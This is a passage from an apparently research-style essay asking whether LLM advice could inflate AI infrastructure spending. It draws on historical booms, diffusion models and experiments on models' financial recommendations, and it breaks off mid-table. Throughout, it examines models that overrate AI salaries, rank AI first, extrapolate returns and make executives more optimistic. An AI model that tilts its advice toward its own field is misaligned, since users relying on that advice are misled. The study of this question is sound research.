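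Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in a year. Internet traffic grew nearly that fast in 1995 and 1996, at about tenfold a year. But by 1997 growth had slowed to about 100 per cent a year, as Coffman and Odlyzko reported in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998). It stayed between roughly 70 and 150 per cent a year for the rest of the boom. Over four years, traffic that doubles every year grows 16-fold, while traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 25,000-fold.

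The measured rate is an estimate, since most carriers kept their traffic figures secret, but other evidence supports it. The consultancy RHK put growth at about 200 per cent a year, higher than Odlyzko's figure but far below the claimed doubling every three months. A study by J. P. Morgan and McKinsey estimated about 100 per cent, though it drew partly on Coffman and Odlyzko's work. Odlyzko also showed that the claim could not be true. Given the known traffic at the end of 1994, it would have meant about 1.5 million bits per second for every internet user, day and night, by the end of 2000. Most users had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

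The error seems to have come from confusing capacity with traffic. People familiar with UUNet told Dreazen that the company routinely counted its fibre capacity as traffic. O'Dell wrote in late 2000 that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. This confusion could make the claim look self-confirming, because a company that built more fibre expecting traffic would then report faster growth.

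It is unclear whether anyone meant to mislead. WorldCom denied it. In *off-topic*, a reply on the mailing list, Yu (2010) recalled that the statement was about UUNet's own traffic and relied on real statistics from a short period. Odlyzko answered that UUNet's executives had mostly meant capacity, and only that of their own network. In both accounts, a statement about one company became a statement about the whole internet.

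The false figure survived partly because nobody published a better one. CAIDA's *what happened instead of measurement* explains that the US government funded the backbone and measured its traffic until the mid-1990s, but after it withdrew there were no real public data. Many experienced engineers at large carriers knew the claim was wrong. Odlyzko reports in a summary of the mailing list replies that some kept quiet out of loyalty to colleagues. The carrier Genuity kept quiet because investors who believed the claim would have concluded from its slower growth that it was losing customers.

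The number was also useful inside companies. At the end of 2000, Odlyzko, who then worked at AT&T, persuaded managers of its internet business that traffic was only doubling each year. Their own traffic was growing about fourfold, so they were gaining market share, but many of them seemed disappointed. The belief that they were falling behind had helped them get money from the rest of the company.

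It is harder to say how much fibre was laid because of the claim. According to Dreazen's headline, the data "drove" the glut, and former regulator Reed Hundt thought the markets had believed the claim completely. But Kevin Werbach, another former official at the regulator, pointed out that nobody had forced the companies to build so many redundant networks. Cheap money and rivalry might have produced a glut anyway. The episode does show that one company's mistaken figure can reach a government department, financial analysts and the people who order construction within about three years.

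This weakens one possible sign of AI steering. If reports from many banks and consultancies contained the same inflated forecast for compute demand, the cause could be an LLM that all their authors had used, but it could also be one executive whose claim was widely repeated. An investigator would have to trace the number back to its origin, as Odlyzko and Dreazen did, because the two cases would differ only in where the number came from.

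### How big were these booms?

Published figures for the size of past manias differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. Some cover spending in the peak year, others cover the whole boom, and others include money that investors promised but never paid. The table compares each amount with one year's GDP, using 1839 for the first railway boom, 1847 for the second and 2000 for the American figures.

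| Boom | What the figure counts | Amount | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1830s | Spending in 1839, the peak year | £11 million | 2% |
| Railways, 1830s | Full cost of the completed lines | about £75 million | 14% |
| Railways, 1840s | Spending in 1847, the peak year | £43.9 million | 7.3% |
| Railways, 1840s | All spending from 1844 to 1850 | £163 million | 27% |
| Railways, 1840s | Capital promised in Parliament's two lists | £205 million | 34% |
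| US technology, 2000 | One year of business spending on computers, software and communications equipment | $402 billion | 4% |
| US long-distance fibre | Construction over the whole boom | roughly $100 billion | 1% |

The railway spending and GDP figures come from Odlyzko's compilation of later scholarship, the promised capital from Campbell and Turner, and the American technology figure from Doms. The fibre figure is also Odlyzko's and gives only the order of magnitude. The railway mania of the 1840s was 7 per cent of GDP measured by spending and 34 per cent measured by promised capital. For its predecessor, the figures were 2 and 14 per cent. The spending figure for the 1840s, 7.3 per cent, is the appropriate one to compare with this year's AI capex.

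Even the yearly shares are hard to compare across centuries, because Victorian governments taxed far less than modern ones. Odlyzko notes that railway spending in 1847 would equal about $1.1 trillion in the United States in 2009 if scaled by GDP, but about $3.7 trillion if scaled by tax revenue.

Estimates for fibre also vary with what they include. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* counted $35 billion worldwide for new communications networks over two years. The consultant Mark Bruneau tried to estimate only the excess by comparing what American carriers spent from 1997 to 2002 with what the growth in traffic justified. The excess was at least $70 billion, according to Mondaq's *FNUSA publishes report on the $70 billion fiber optic mistake*, a company announcement that quotes the *Boston Globe*. That figure depends on Bruneau's view of how much spending was rational.

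### Electricity, and larger samples

American electricity in the 1920s fits the pattern only in part. The share of homes with electricity rose from about a third to about two thirds over the decade. Promoters such as Samuel Insull bought up local power companies through layers of holding companies, many of which borrowed against their shares in the layer below. Utility shares soared until 1929, and Insull's group collapsed in 1932. But the holding companies' debts were a bigger problem than idle power stations, and demand for electricity kept growing over the long run. So an infrastructure boom can end in financial disaster without much overbuilding.

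In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You identified 40 occasions since the 1920s on which the shares of an American industry at least doubled within two years and also beat the market by a wide margin. In 21 of them, the shares then fell by 40 per cent or more within two years, so calling every such rise a bubble would have been wrong almost half the time. Steeper rises were more likely to end in a crash. Yet average returns after all 40 rises were not unusually low, because shares in some of the industries kept climbing.

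In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch compared 88 technologies from the past 150 years, including many that never had a bubble. They found bubbles more likely when nobody knew how the technology would make money, when people could buy shares in companies focused mainly on it, when novices were investing, and when the technology made a good story. Their emphasis on novices fits poorly with Campbell and Turner's findings on the railways, although novices may matter more among later buyers of shares than among those who pay for construction.

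Prices can also rise and crash without anyone being irrational. Lubos Pástor and Pietro Veronesi modeled this in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), and Campbell and Turner mention it as a possible explanation for railway share prices. In the model, a new technology is at first a small part of the economy, so investors can spread its risks, and they pay a lot for its shares because it might turn out to be extremely productive. If it succeeds, the whole economy comes to depend on it. Investors can no longer avoid its risks by holding other assets, so they demand a higher return, which means they pay less for the same future profits. Share prices can therefore fall just as the technology is succeeding.

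This pattern appears most clearly in technologies that succeeded, which are the ones historians mostly study. Technologies that never spread leave few records, and nobody compares AI with them. Famous disasters also attract attention. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes a British boom that added about as much track as the one in the 1840s, but that few people have heard of. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the railway boom of the 1830s, a huge speculative mania that made money for its investors. Anyone who knew only the 1840s and the fibre crash would conclude that such booms always end badly for investors.

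Two detailed cases are also a small basis for a general profile, and much of the evidence on both comes from Odlyzko, who approached them with the same idea of collective delusion. Investors' behavior can differ even between similar episodes. *Riding the Bubble or Taken for a Ride?* (Quinn and Turner, 2021) used the records of 12,000 investors and found that informed investors cut their holdings substantially in the British bicycle mania of the 1890s. Many railway insiders of the 1840s instead kept putting money into new lines.

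### The profile of an ordinary mania

With those cautions, a rough profile of an ordinary infrastructure mania is possible. It starts with a technology that works and has recently paid off or grown very fast, so the optimists have real evidence. They assume that the fast growth will continue, and hardly anyone adds up how much all the planned projects would have to earn. Companies that each expect to win the same customers build competing networks. Much of the money comes from people who know business well, and some of it depends on debt or promises of later payment. Construction can continue long after share prices have fallen.

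All of these features could also appear in a boom that AI systems had made larger. Biased forecasts from LLMs would make demand look higher than it was, as UUNet's figure did. If AI advice made managers afraid of falling behind, their spending plans might look like those of AT&T's internet business in 2000.

Ignored warnings are no better as a sign of AI influence, since investors in earlier booms kept spending even after credible critics published clear figures about excess capacity. Railway investors went on paying for years after Lardner's survey, and fibre companies kept building for at least two years after Coffman and Odlyzko published the real growth rate. In both booms, many of the people who could have corrected the mistake had good reasons not to.

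## Narrative research: telling contagion from a common source

Some people read UUNet's claim about internet traffic in a government report, and others heard it from an executive or analyst who already believed it. An idea that passes from person to person tends to spread slowly at first and then speed up, while an idea that many people get from the same source can spread fastest at the start. A widely used LLM is one such source, so how fast enthusiasm for compute spreads early on might help show where it comes from.

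### A story as an epidemic

In *Narrative Economics*, Shiller (2017) urged economists to study how popular stories spread and affect spending. He defines a narrative as a simple story or explanation that people like to repeat because it stirs emotions or serves their interests. "Companies without enough compute will be left behind" would qualify.

Shiller borrows a model that Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927 to describe epidemics. It divides a population into *S* people who have not heard the story, *I* people who are spreading it and *R* people who have lost interest:

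d*S*/d*t* = −*cSI*

d*I*/d*t* = *cSI* − *rI*

d*R*/d*t* = *rI*

The contagion rate *c* measures how easily the story passes from person to person, and *r* is the rate at which people lose interest. New spreaders come from meetings between the first two groups, so their number depends on *S* times *I*.

Shiller's example starts with one person in a group of 100 knowing the story, with *c* at 0.005 and *r* at 0.05. At first, about 0.5 people hear it per unit of time (0.005 × 99 × 1) and only 0.05 lose interest. The number of spreaders grows as long as *cS* is larger than *r*, which here means as long as more than ten people haven't heard the story. Then it falls, although *c* and *r* have not changed. Nearly everyone eventually hears the story, but if people lost interest ten times as fast, it would reach only about 14 of the 100.

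In this model, how far a story spreads depends on the ratio of *c* to *r*, and a false story can have a high ratio. A slight rise in *c* can start an epidemic that nobody notices until much later, when its cause is hard to find. So if LLMs made a story about compute a little easier to retell, the effect might show up long after the change.

Shiller's main example is the Laffer curve, which relates tax rates to tax revenue. The economist Arthur Laffer supposedly drew it on a restaurant napkin in 1974, but the story spread widely only after the journalist Jude Wanniski published it in 1978. Newspaper mentions peaked in 1981 and then declined for many years, roughly as the model predicts. Since one magazine article seems to have started the epidemic, even this example combines contagion with a common source.

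Shiller knew of no controlled experiment showing that narratives cause booms or recessions. People may also tell hopeful stories because business is already good.

### Optimism in company filings

Flynn and Sastry (2024), in *The Macroeconomics of Narratives*, looked for evidence in 100,936 annual reports from 1995 to 2018 that American public companies filed with their regulator. They counted positive and negative words using a dictionary made for financial texts, in which a word like "liability" does not count as negative. They classed a company as optimistic in a given year if its balance of positive over negative words was above the median for the whole sample.

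Optimistic companies increased their workforce by about 3.6 percentage points more in a year than pessimistic ones, after accounting for lasting differences between companies and each industry's conditions that year. Adding controls for productivity and finances lowers the estimate to between 2.5 and 3.2 points. *How Animal Spirits Affect the Economy* (2025), the economists' later summary, gives 2.6. Investment rose by a similar amount.

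Optimistic companies did not become more productive afterwards, their profitability and share returns fell, and their managers' sales forecasts were more likely to be too high. This is evidence against the explanation that managers were optimistic because they knew something good about their company's future. Hiring changed by similar amounts when a company's tone shifted after its chief executive died, fell ill or retired, which makes it more likely that the optimism itself affected hiring.

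To measure contagion, Flynn and Sastry estimated how a company's chance of being optimistic depended on the previous year:

chance of optimism = 0.209 × own optimism + 0.290 × share of optimistic companies + 0.804 × GDP growth + a constant for each company

Suppose the share of optimistic companies jumps by 10 percentage points. If GDP growth does not change, about 5 points of the jump remain after one year and 2.5 after two. Of the 5 points, 2.1 remain because companies tend to stay optimistic, and contagion adds the other 2.9. So general optimism fades without new support. But Flynn and Sastry could not rule out that many narrower stories are contagious enough to take over, and their 2025 summary gives stories about new technologies as an example.

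Companies might also become optimistic together because they all see the same good news. Controlling for economic growth in earlier and later years left the contagion estimate at 0.339, and adding growth in each company's industry lowered it to 0.235, with a wide margin of error. These controls would account for a shared economic boom, but not for companies reading the same newspaper or using the same adviser. A better test used shifts in optimism specific to individual large companies, and optimism still spread to other companies.

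The data end four years before ChatGPT appeared, so they show that corporate optimism could spread and raise investment without LLMs. A similar figure for recent years would not be evidence of AI steering. A higher figure might be, but companies could also be copying one another more for other reasons.

### The Bass model

The epidemic equations have no term for a source that speaks to everyone at once. Shiller suggests that modern media may simply raise the contagion rate, but this hides the difference between hearing a story from a convert and reading it in an advertisement. The marketing scholar Frank Bass kept the two apart in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), which tested a model of first purchases on eleven household products. In each period, the share of people who adopt is:

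new adopters = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

Here *F* is the share of people who have already adopted, or in this case been persuaded by the story. The pull of an outside source is *p*, which stays the same however many people have adopted. *q* sets the pull of earlier adopters, which grows with their number. The last factor, 1 − *F*, is the share not yet persuaded.

The table applies the formula to two cases, both starting with nobody persuaded. For example, in the second period of the contagion case, new adopters make up (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01) × 0.99, or about 1.5 per cent, of the population.

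| Period | Contagion (*p* = 0.01, *q* = 0.5): newly persuaded | Total | Common source (*p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.05): newly persuaded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 16.8% | 36.8% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 4.7% | 13.8% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 7.9% | 11.1% | 61.7% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 12.4% | 8.8% | 70.6% |
| 6 | 6.3% | 18.7% | 6.9% | 77.5% |
| 8 | 10.6% | 37.7% | 4.1% | 87.0% |
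| 10 | 13.0% | 63.1% | 2.4% | 92.6% |

With strong contagion, few people adopt the story at first because there are few people to pass it on. Adoption speeds up until the tenth period, then slows as fewer people are left to persuade. With a strong outside source, a fifth of the population adopts the story immediately, and fewer new people adopt it in each later period.

Differences in how easily people are swayed blur this contrast less than one might expect. Young (2016), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, proved that adoption driven only by a constant outside source slows down from the start, whatever the mix of people, because the most easily persuaded adopt first and leave a smaller, more stubborn group. Young also proved that contagion, with or without an outside source, cannot make adoption speed up once half of the eventual adopters have joined.

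Acceleration beyond the halfway point would therefore suggest a different process, such as people waiting until enough others have adopted or until they have seen that adoption pays. Companies that build data centres after seeing rivals profit from them would fit the second case, and their decision might be sound. But Young's proofs assume a large population that mixes at random, and a handful of hyperscalers watching one another doesn't fit that assumption.

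### Why a chatbot should raise *p*

A widely used chatbot can give much the same answer to thousands of finance chiefs who have never met. They don't have to be enthusiastic already or hear the story from an earlier convert. If the answer makes investment in compute look attractive, the chatbot adds to *p*. This happens even if the answer is fair, so a high *p* is evidence of AI steering only if the chatbot's answers lean towards AI.

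Many other sources work in the same way. *Narrative-Driven Fluctuations in Sentiment* (Macaulay and Song, 2022) linked news reports to Twitter posts and found that people exposed to stories of a coming recession were more pessimistic. Those people may have been more pessimistic to begin with. Surveys that Shiller ran with two colleagues give a cleaner example. Investors thought a stock market crash was more likely if there had been an earthquake within 30 miles of them in the past 30 days. An earthquake could make neighbours more fearful at the same time without any of them persuading the others.

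Earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts, also reach many people at once. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) reports that adding the text of these calls to a company's financial figures makes analysts' expectations much easier to predict. This is consistent with analysts taking their views partly from executives, although both may be responding to the same facts. When a hyperscaler's chief executive predicts a compute shortage on a call, every analyst who covers the company hears it the same day. A government announcement of a national AI programme could similarly influence many builders and lenders at once.

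The launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 was a common source. *The Influence of ChatGPT on Artificial Intelligence Related Crypto Assets* (Saggu and Ante, 2023) compared 16 AI-themed crypto assets with a weighted mix of others that had moved similarly before the launch. The AI assets gained an extra 10.7 to 15.6 per cent in the first month and 35.5 to 41.3 per cent over two months, although many had no connection to ChatGPT. The gains were much smaller in a broader group of 86 assets. Google searches about AI helped explain the prices only after the launch.

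ChatGPT's launch reached everyone at once, but the gap in prices kept widening for two months, so contagion among investors may have followed. The gains also wouldn't show that AI was steering investors, who could have become excited because ChatGPT existed, whatever it told its users about AI.

Researchers have also begun to measure the AI story directly. Flynn and Sastry's 2025 summary lists excitement about AI among the narratives they tracked in company documents, and *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses financial news to study how investors treat AI's risks. Counting mentions shows how common a story is, but finding out whether readers got it from a chatbot, a newspaper or a competitor also requires knowing what each reader had read.

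### Can anyone estimate *p* and *q*?

The Bass formula is easy to fit to a curve of total adoption, but the result may be misleading. Van den Bulte and Joshi (2006) caution in *New Product Diffusion with Influentials and Imitators* that researchers can rarely identify the cause of adoption from such totals. A steadily falling price, for example, can produce the same slow start and later acceleration as contagion, because more and more buyers can afford the product. The price of computing has fallen for decades, and this alone could make the curve of AI investment look like contagion.

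An outside source that grows stronger can also look like contagion. Suppose nobody influences anyone else, so *q* is zero, but chatbot use spreads and *p* doubles each period, from 0.02 to 0.16 over four periods. The newly persuaded then make up 2.0, 3.9, 7.5 and 13.8 per cent of the population in those periods. Young's result rules out this acceleration only for a source of constant strength, and chatbot use has grown enormously since 2022.

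Even detailed data can mislead if they leave out a common source. In the 1950s, sociologists studied how doctors in four Illinois cities began to prescribe tetracycline, a new antibiotic. The study became a famous example of social contagion because doctors seemed to adopt the drug after their colleagues had. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, reanalyzed the data on 121 of these doctors and added a possible common source, advertising, measured by the number of advertising pages in three medical magazines. Lederle, the first company to sell the drug, had also budgeted for 105 mailings to every U.S. doctor in a single year.

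When the analysis left out advertising, doctors whose contacts had all adopted had two to three times the odds of adopting as doctors whose contacts had not. When it included advertising, none of the four measures of contagion was statistically significant, but Lederle's advertising was. Van den Bulte and Lilien compare such cases to the sociologist Max Weber's example of people in the street who all put up umbrellas when it starts to rain. But advertising and adoption by colleagues grew over the same months, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.80, so the data could not sharply separate their effects.

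The doctors' accounts suggest that both contagion and a common source played a part. Of 87 who described how they learned about the drug, 52 per cent first heard of it from a sales representative and 10 per cent from a colleague. The last source before they adopted it was a representative for 5 per cent and a colleague for 28 per cent. A common source seems to have made doctors aware of the drug, and some then turned to colleagues before prescribing it.

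Later studies of doctors have found contagion even after accounting for marketing. Iyengar and colleagues (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, found it in data on individual doctors and their contacts, and heavy users of a drug influenced others more. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* reports that sales visits and nearby colleagues both affected doctors in Manhattan, and that contagion added about 11 per cent to the effect of marketing. Researchers can therefore estimate both influences when they know who adopted when, who knew whom and what the outside source was doing.

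Researchers know much less about AI investment. A company can approve one data hall this year and five the next, whereas a doctor either prescribes a drug or does not. The company's capex figures appear long after somebody was persuaded to invest. Because a few hyperscalers do most of the building, there are few decisions to compare. Nobody knows how large the buildout will eventually be, so researchers cannot tell whether it has passed the halfway point.

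An estimate of *p* would also combine the influence of chatbots with that of newspapers, earnings calls and ministers' speeches. To separate them, researchers would need data equivalent to Lederle's advertising pages, such as a record of how much each company used each model and how favourable that model's answers about AI were.

Surveys could fill part of the gap. NHH's *Narratives about the Macroeconomy* (2026) describes a study in which Peter Andre and four co-authors asked more than 10,000 American households and 100 experts to explain a surge in inflation in their own words, then mapped the causes each person named. Researchers could ask finance chiefs why they expect demand for compute to grow and where they first came across that explanation. Some would have forgotten, and others might not want to admit that it came from a chatbot.

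### When people and models repeat each other

Most people who hear an idea that came from an LLM may hear it from another person. In the 1940s, researchers studying American elections suggested that ideas pass from radio and print to a few attentive people, who then persuade everyone else. Van den Bulte and Joshi built this "two-step flow" into the Bass model by dividing the population into influentials and imitators. Their version fitted 33 sets of adoption data better than the standard Bass model.

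Suppose a fifth of investors consult a chatbot, which persuades 20 per cent of those still unconvinced in each period. The other four fifths only copy other investors, with a *q* of 0.5. In the first period, 4 per cent of all investors are persuaded. The share of investors newly persuaded then rises every period until the seventh, when it reaches 12 per cent. By then 55 per cent of investors believe the story, and fewer than a third of them got it from the chatbot.

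Someone who saw only the total number of converts would probably conclude that the story had spread by contagion. Other people did persuade most of the converts, but nobody would have believed the story without the chatbot. A slow start followed by acceleration therefore makes it unlikely that a strong, constant source persuaded most people directly, but it does not rule out AI influence.

The two-step model can also produce a lull if most influentials have adopted before the imitators start adopting. A pause in AI investment followed by a second surge might therefore reflect the order in which people heard the story rather than a fall and recovery in demand.

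Influence can run in a circle as well. LLMs learn from what people write, so their enthusiasm about AI may grow as people become more enthusiastic, and people may then repeat what the LLMs tell them. In the simplest case, a chatbot's pull has a fixed part *p* and a part *kF* that grows with the share of people already persuaded. The formula becomes:

new adopters = (*p* + *kF* + *qF*)(1 − *F*) = (*p* + (*k* + *q*)*F*)(1 − *F*)

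The curve depends only on the sum of *k* and *q*, so no amount of data on total adoption could distinguish people persuading one another from chatbots echoing people's enthusiasm back to them.

Timing might help a little in telling contagion from a common source. A model that relies on its training text repeats the enthusiasm of some months ago until its developer releases a new version, so its influence should change in steps, with each release. But a chatbot that searches the web can pick up the day's headlines with almost no delay.

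A model can cause accidental steering by repeating people's excessive hopes as a forecast, without adding to them. Software that detects AI-written text might show that an analyst drafted a report with an LLM, but the analyst could have been just as hopeful before using it.

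## Experiments on AI advice and the people who take it

An experiment can show whether an LLM made someone more hopeful about AI, because the researcher decides who consults the model and what they ask. Researchers have studied the models' answers far more than what people do with those answers.

### How often models recommend AI

Trabelsi and colleagues ran three experiments on the same eleven models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini released between May and July 2026. One was the title swap that raised predicted salaries. In another, they asked the models for five ranked recommendations on what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose or what kind of company to start. They asked 20 questions, each in five wordings, such as "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?"

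AI or machine learning appeared in about 75 per cent of the lists, and the models usually put it first when they included it. Nearly every list of start-up ideas and fields of study had it, but only 61 per cent of the career lists and 41 per cent of the investment lists did. The investment figure depends partly on the choice of questions, because some prompts asked for asset classes, such as shares and bonds, and AI is an unlikely answer to those.

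Trabelsi and colleagues call this result prominence rather than bias, because nobody knows how often a good adviser would recommend AI. If AI was among the five most promising sectors in 2026, a list without it would have been worse. All the prompts also asked for the top, best or most promising options at the moment, and Trabelsi and colleagues mention a parallel study in which such wording made models recommend AI more often. Someone who asks how to save safely for thirty years may get a different list.

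### Whether models overrate it

Trabelsi and colleagues tested for bias in salary estimates by comparing the models' predictions with recorded pay for 2,004 jobs from US government records. Half the jobs were in AI, and the two halves were matched by occupation, state, industry, year and level of pay. On average, the models overestimated AI salaries by 11.0 per cent and other salaries by 3.5 per cent, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. In the pairs used for the title swap, recorded pay was 2.7 per cent higher for the AI job, but an AI title raised predicted pay by about 10 per cent, nearly four times the real difference.

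The benchmark may be too low, because the records give the prevailing wage, which is the standard pay for an occupation in an area, and an employer may pay more. If AI specialists earn well above the standard for their occupation, some of the models' apparent overestimate would be accurate. The swap still shows how an AI title changes a model's answer, but not what the retitled job would have paid.

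The remaining experiment compared AI only with closely related fields. The models predicted how many degrees and other credentials American college programmes awarded in a year, for 304 yearly records from AI programmes and 304 from fields such as computer science and cybersecurity. They overestimated awards from AI programmes by about 28 per cent more than awards from the others, with a margin of error from 13 to 46 per cent. General enthusiasm for technology would not explain this, since all the programmes were in computing.

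Many of the counts were tiny, however. In 209 of the 608 records the programme had awarded nothing, so Trabelsi and colleagues added one to every predicted and actual count before dividing. A prediction of four for a programme that awarded none then counts as a fivefold overestimate. Among programmes with a record from the previous year, the gap shrank to about 15 per cent. The bias seems to be strongest where a model has no track record to go on, as is often the case when forecasting demand for a new AI service.

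None of these experiments involved forecasting demand for compute. Trabelsi and colleagues also gave the models no web search and turned off or minimized step-by-step reasoning where they could. A finance team would probably use both, and nobody knows whether the models would still show the same lean if it did.

Models may also favour text that other models wrote. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of advertisements for the same product, one by a person and one by an LLM, and asked which product to recommend. When GPT-4 wrote the AI version, models chose it 89 per cent of the time and human raters preferred it 36 per cent of the time. The gap was smaller for summaries of scientific papers (78 per cent for models against 61 for people) and films (70 against 58). The models tested are now old, and only 13 people supplied the human ratings.

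This preference is for a style of writing, not for AI as an investment. If a lender used an LLM to sort loan applications, the preference would help anyone who had written their application with an LLM, whatever the loan was for. It would favour compute only if people proposing data centres used LLMs more than other applicants did, which is plausible but untested.

### Which shares they pick

Investment advice from models tends to concentrate on a few names. Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, put 16,200 prompts to seven models, repeated each five times, and measured the concentration with the Gini index:

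Gini index = Σ (2*i* − *n* − 1) *x*ᵢ / (*n* Σ *x*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of different products a model recommended, and *x*ᵢ is how often it recommended product *i*, with products ordered from least to most recommended. The index is 0 if every product is recommended equally often and approaches 1 if one product gets nearly all the recommendations. If a model recommends three shares once each and a fourth 97 times, the index is (−3 − 1 + 1 + 291) / (4 × 100), or 0.72.

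The index averaged 0.95 for the amounts of money that models recommended putting into shares. Microsoft was among the top three shares for all seven models, and Apple was among the top two for six of them. The Chinese model Qwen-Plus put almost 32 per cent of the money into Apple. Instructions to be fair, to think step by step or to answer quickly lowered the index by only 0.02 on average.

But the index also rises when a model occasionally names something obscure. If the model in the example mentioned six more shares once each, its index would rise to 0.82, although its advice would be slightly more varied. Apple and Microsoft are also among the largest companies in the world, so a fund that copied the market would hold a lot of both. Zhi and colleagues did not compare the models with such a fund. As with the 75 per cent figure for AI, nobody has said what the right amount would be.

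The full lists of shares that any two models recommended overlapped only partly, never scoring above 0.39 on a scale where 1 means identical lists. When Zhi and colleagues asked how to divide money between kinds of investment, GPT-4o favored savings accounts, and every model gave the least to cryptocurrencies. So the models tended to recommend the same few famous companies, including the hyperscaler Microsoft, but did not favor risky investments in general.

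In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six models equally strong invented arguments for buying and selling each of 427 large American shares, and asked for a decision ten times per share. Because the arguments were balanced, a consistent choice had to come from the model's existing bias about the company. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Scout were the most consistent, and four of the models were clearly more consistent on larger companies. Lee and colleagues describe this as a preference for large companies, but their score counts ten decisions to sell the same as ten decisions to buy. A high score for technology shares, such as DeepSeek-V3's, therefore shows consistent decisions, which may have been to sell.

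Lee and colleagues then added evidence against the model's view. Given only this evidence, the model nearly always changed its decision. Given two arguments for its view and three against, it changed far less often, especially if its view had been firm. In another version, the supporting arguments predicted a 5 per cent move in the share price and the opposing ones a 15 per cent move the other way, yet most models changed their decision less than 60 per cent of the time. If a model that favoured AI behaved like this, a planner could give it several reasons for caution and still get much the same forecast. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that newer models that reason at length may simply compare the numbers.

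### Optimism without any view of AI

A model could favour AI shares just because they have gone up. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the task from 1,283 contests that people had entered earlier, which was to rank ten unnamed shares for the week ahead from twelve weeks of returns. The model ranked recent winners highly, as the people had. Short-term winners in the data tended to fall back, so the shares it ranked higher tended to do slightly worse. Its forecasts also followed recent returns for the whole American market, and did so when identical numbers were relabelled as changes in cash flow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar forecasts for the market.

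GPT-4o was also too optimistic on average. For 500 randomly chosen cases since 1926, it forecast a return of 2.0 per cent a month. The shares had averaged 1.38 per cent a month over the preceding ten years and went on to earn 1.12 per cent. Compounded over a year, the forecast comes to 27 per cent and the actual return to 14 per cent. Explaining the bias to the model and having it rewrite its own instructions removed only about 30 per cent of the extrapolation.

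People make these mistakes too. GPT-4o gave ranges for the next month's return that should have contained the outcome 80 per cent of the time, but they did so 69 per cent of the time. In an earlier survey of executives, the figure was 36 per cent, according to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green. Using GPT-4o's guess instead of an executive's could therefore have made a company less overconfident, even though the model's average forecast was too high.

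A model that extrapolates would have recommended railway shares in 1845. It would favour AI investments only while they were rising, and recommend against them after a fall. Lee and colleagues' results seem to contradict the idea that models extrapolate, since their models tended to favour the argument for buying what had recently done badly. But their study used verbal arguments and a forced choice, while Chen and colleagues used columns of numbers. A model may well reproduce the textbook case for buying losers and still extend a trend when given a series of numbers.

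Some of AI models' optimism about shares appears to persist after the market falls. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily calls to buy or sell from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large shares, mostly in technology, from February to November. When all three made a call on the same share, they all recommended buying 97.0 per cent of the time in calm markets and 95.6 per cent after the market had fallen over about a month. Claude recommended selling in 20 of its 1,109 calls. DeepSeek was the most likely to recommend selling, and its proportion of "buy" calls dropped from 82 per cent in calm markets to 68 per cent after a fall, while Claude's dropped only from 100 to 98 per cent.

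The models were also right and wrong together, with a correlation of 0.96 between their errors. Zhang converts this into an effective number of independent advisers:

effective number = 3 / (1 + 2 × correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96) ≈ 1.03

Someone who asked all three was in effect getting one opinion. The majority answer was right 59.9 per cent of the time, while a majority of three independent advisers of the same quality would have been right 64.9 per cent of the time.

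These figures exaggerate the agreement. Zhang left out every "hold", and all three models produced a "buy" or "sell" for only about one in twenty share-day combinations. When all three recommendations are "buy", they must be right or wrong together, so the high correlation adds little to the fact that "sell" recommendations are rare. The data also include few shares from outside technology, so they can't distinguish a bias towards AI from a bias towards shares in general.

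Careful use may reduce some of these problems. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) found that four models' share recommendations contained financial misconceptions and outdated or invented information. With guidance and supervision, however, the models could beat the market, and their forecasts improved when they used companies' official filings. A large company would probably supervise its models more closely than a private investor would.

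### The Nvidia experiment

In the experiment closest to the buildout, nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025, *Research*, in *Harvard Business Review*). According to Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, each participant saw a chart of the recent price and privately forecast where it would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to talk in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards everyone made a new forecast.

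The two groups of managers started with similar expectations. Those who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. At a share price of $130, these would be changes of about 4 and 2 per cent. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, while the discussion groups' revised forecasts proved more accurate. Çelebi gives the direction of these changes in accuracy but not their size. ChatGPT users also became more likely to forecast a price with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

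Because the assignment was random, the $7.31 gap between the two changes is good evidence that consulting ChatGPT and consulting colleagues have different effects. But the experiment had no group that consulted neither, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from ChatGPT. People may also change their forecasts just because they look at a chart for longer. The table shows how the gap would divide under different assumptions about the missing group.

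| Average change if people had consulted nobody | Effect of ChatGPT | Effect of colleagues |
|---|---|---|
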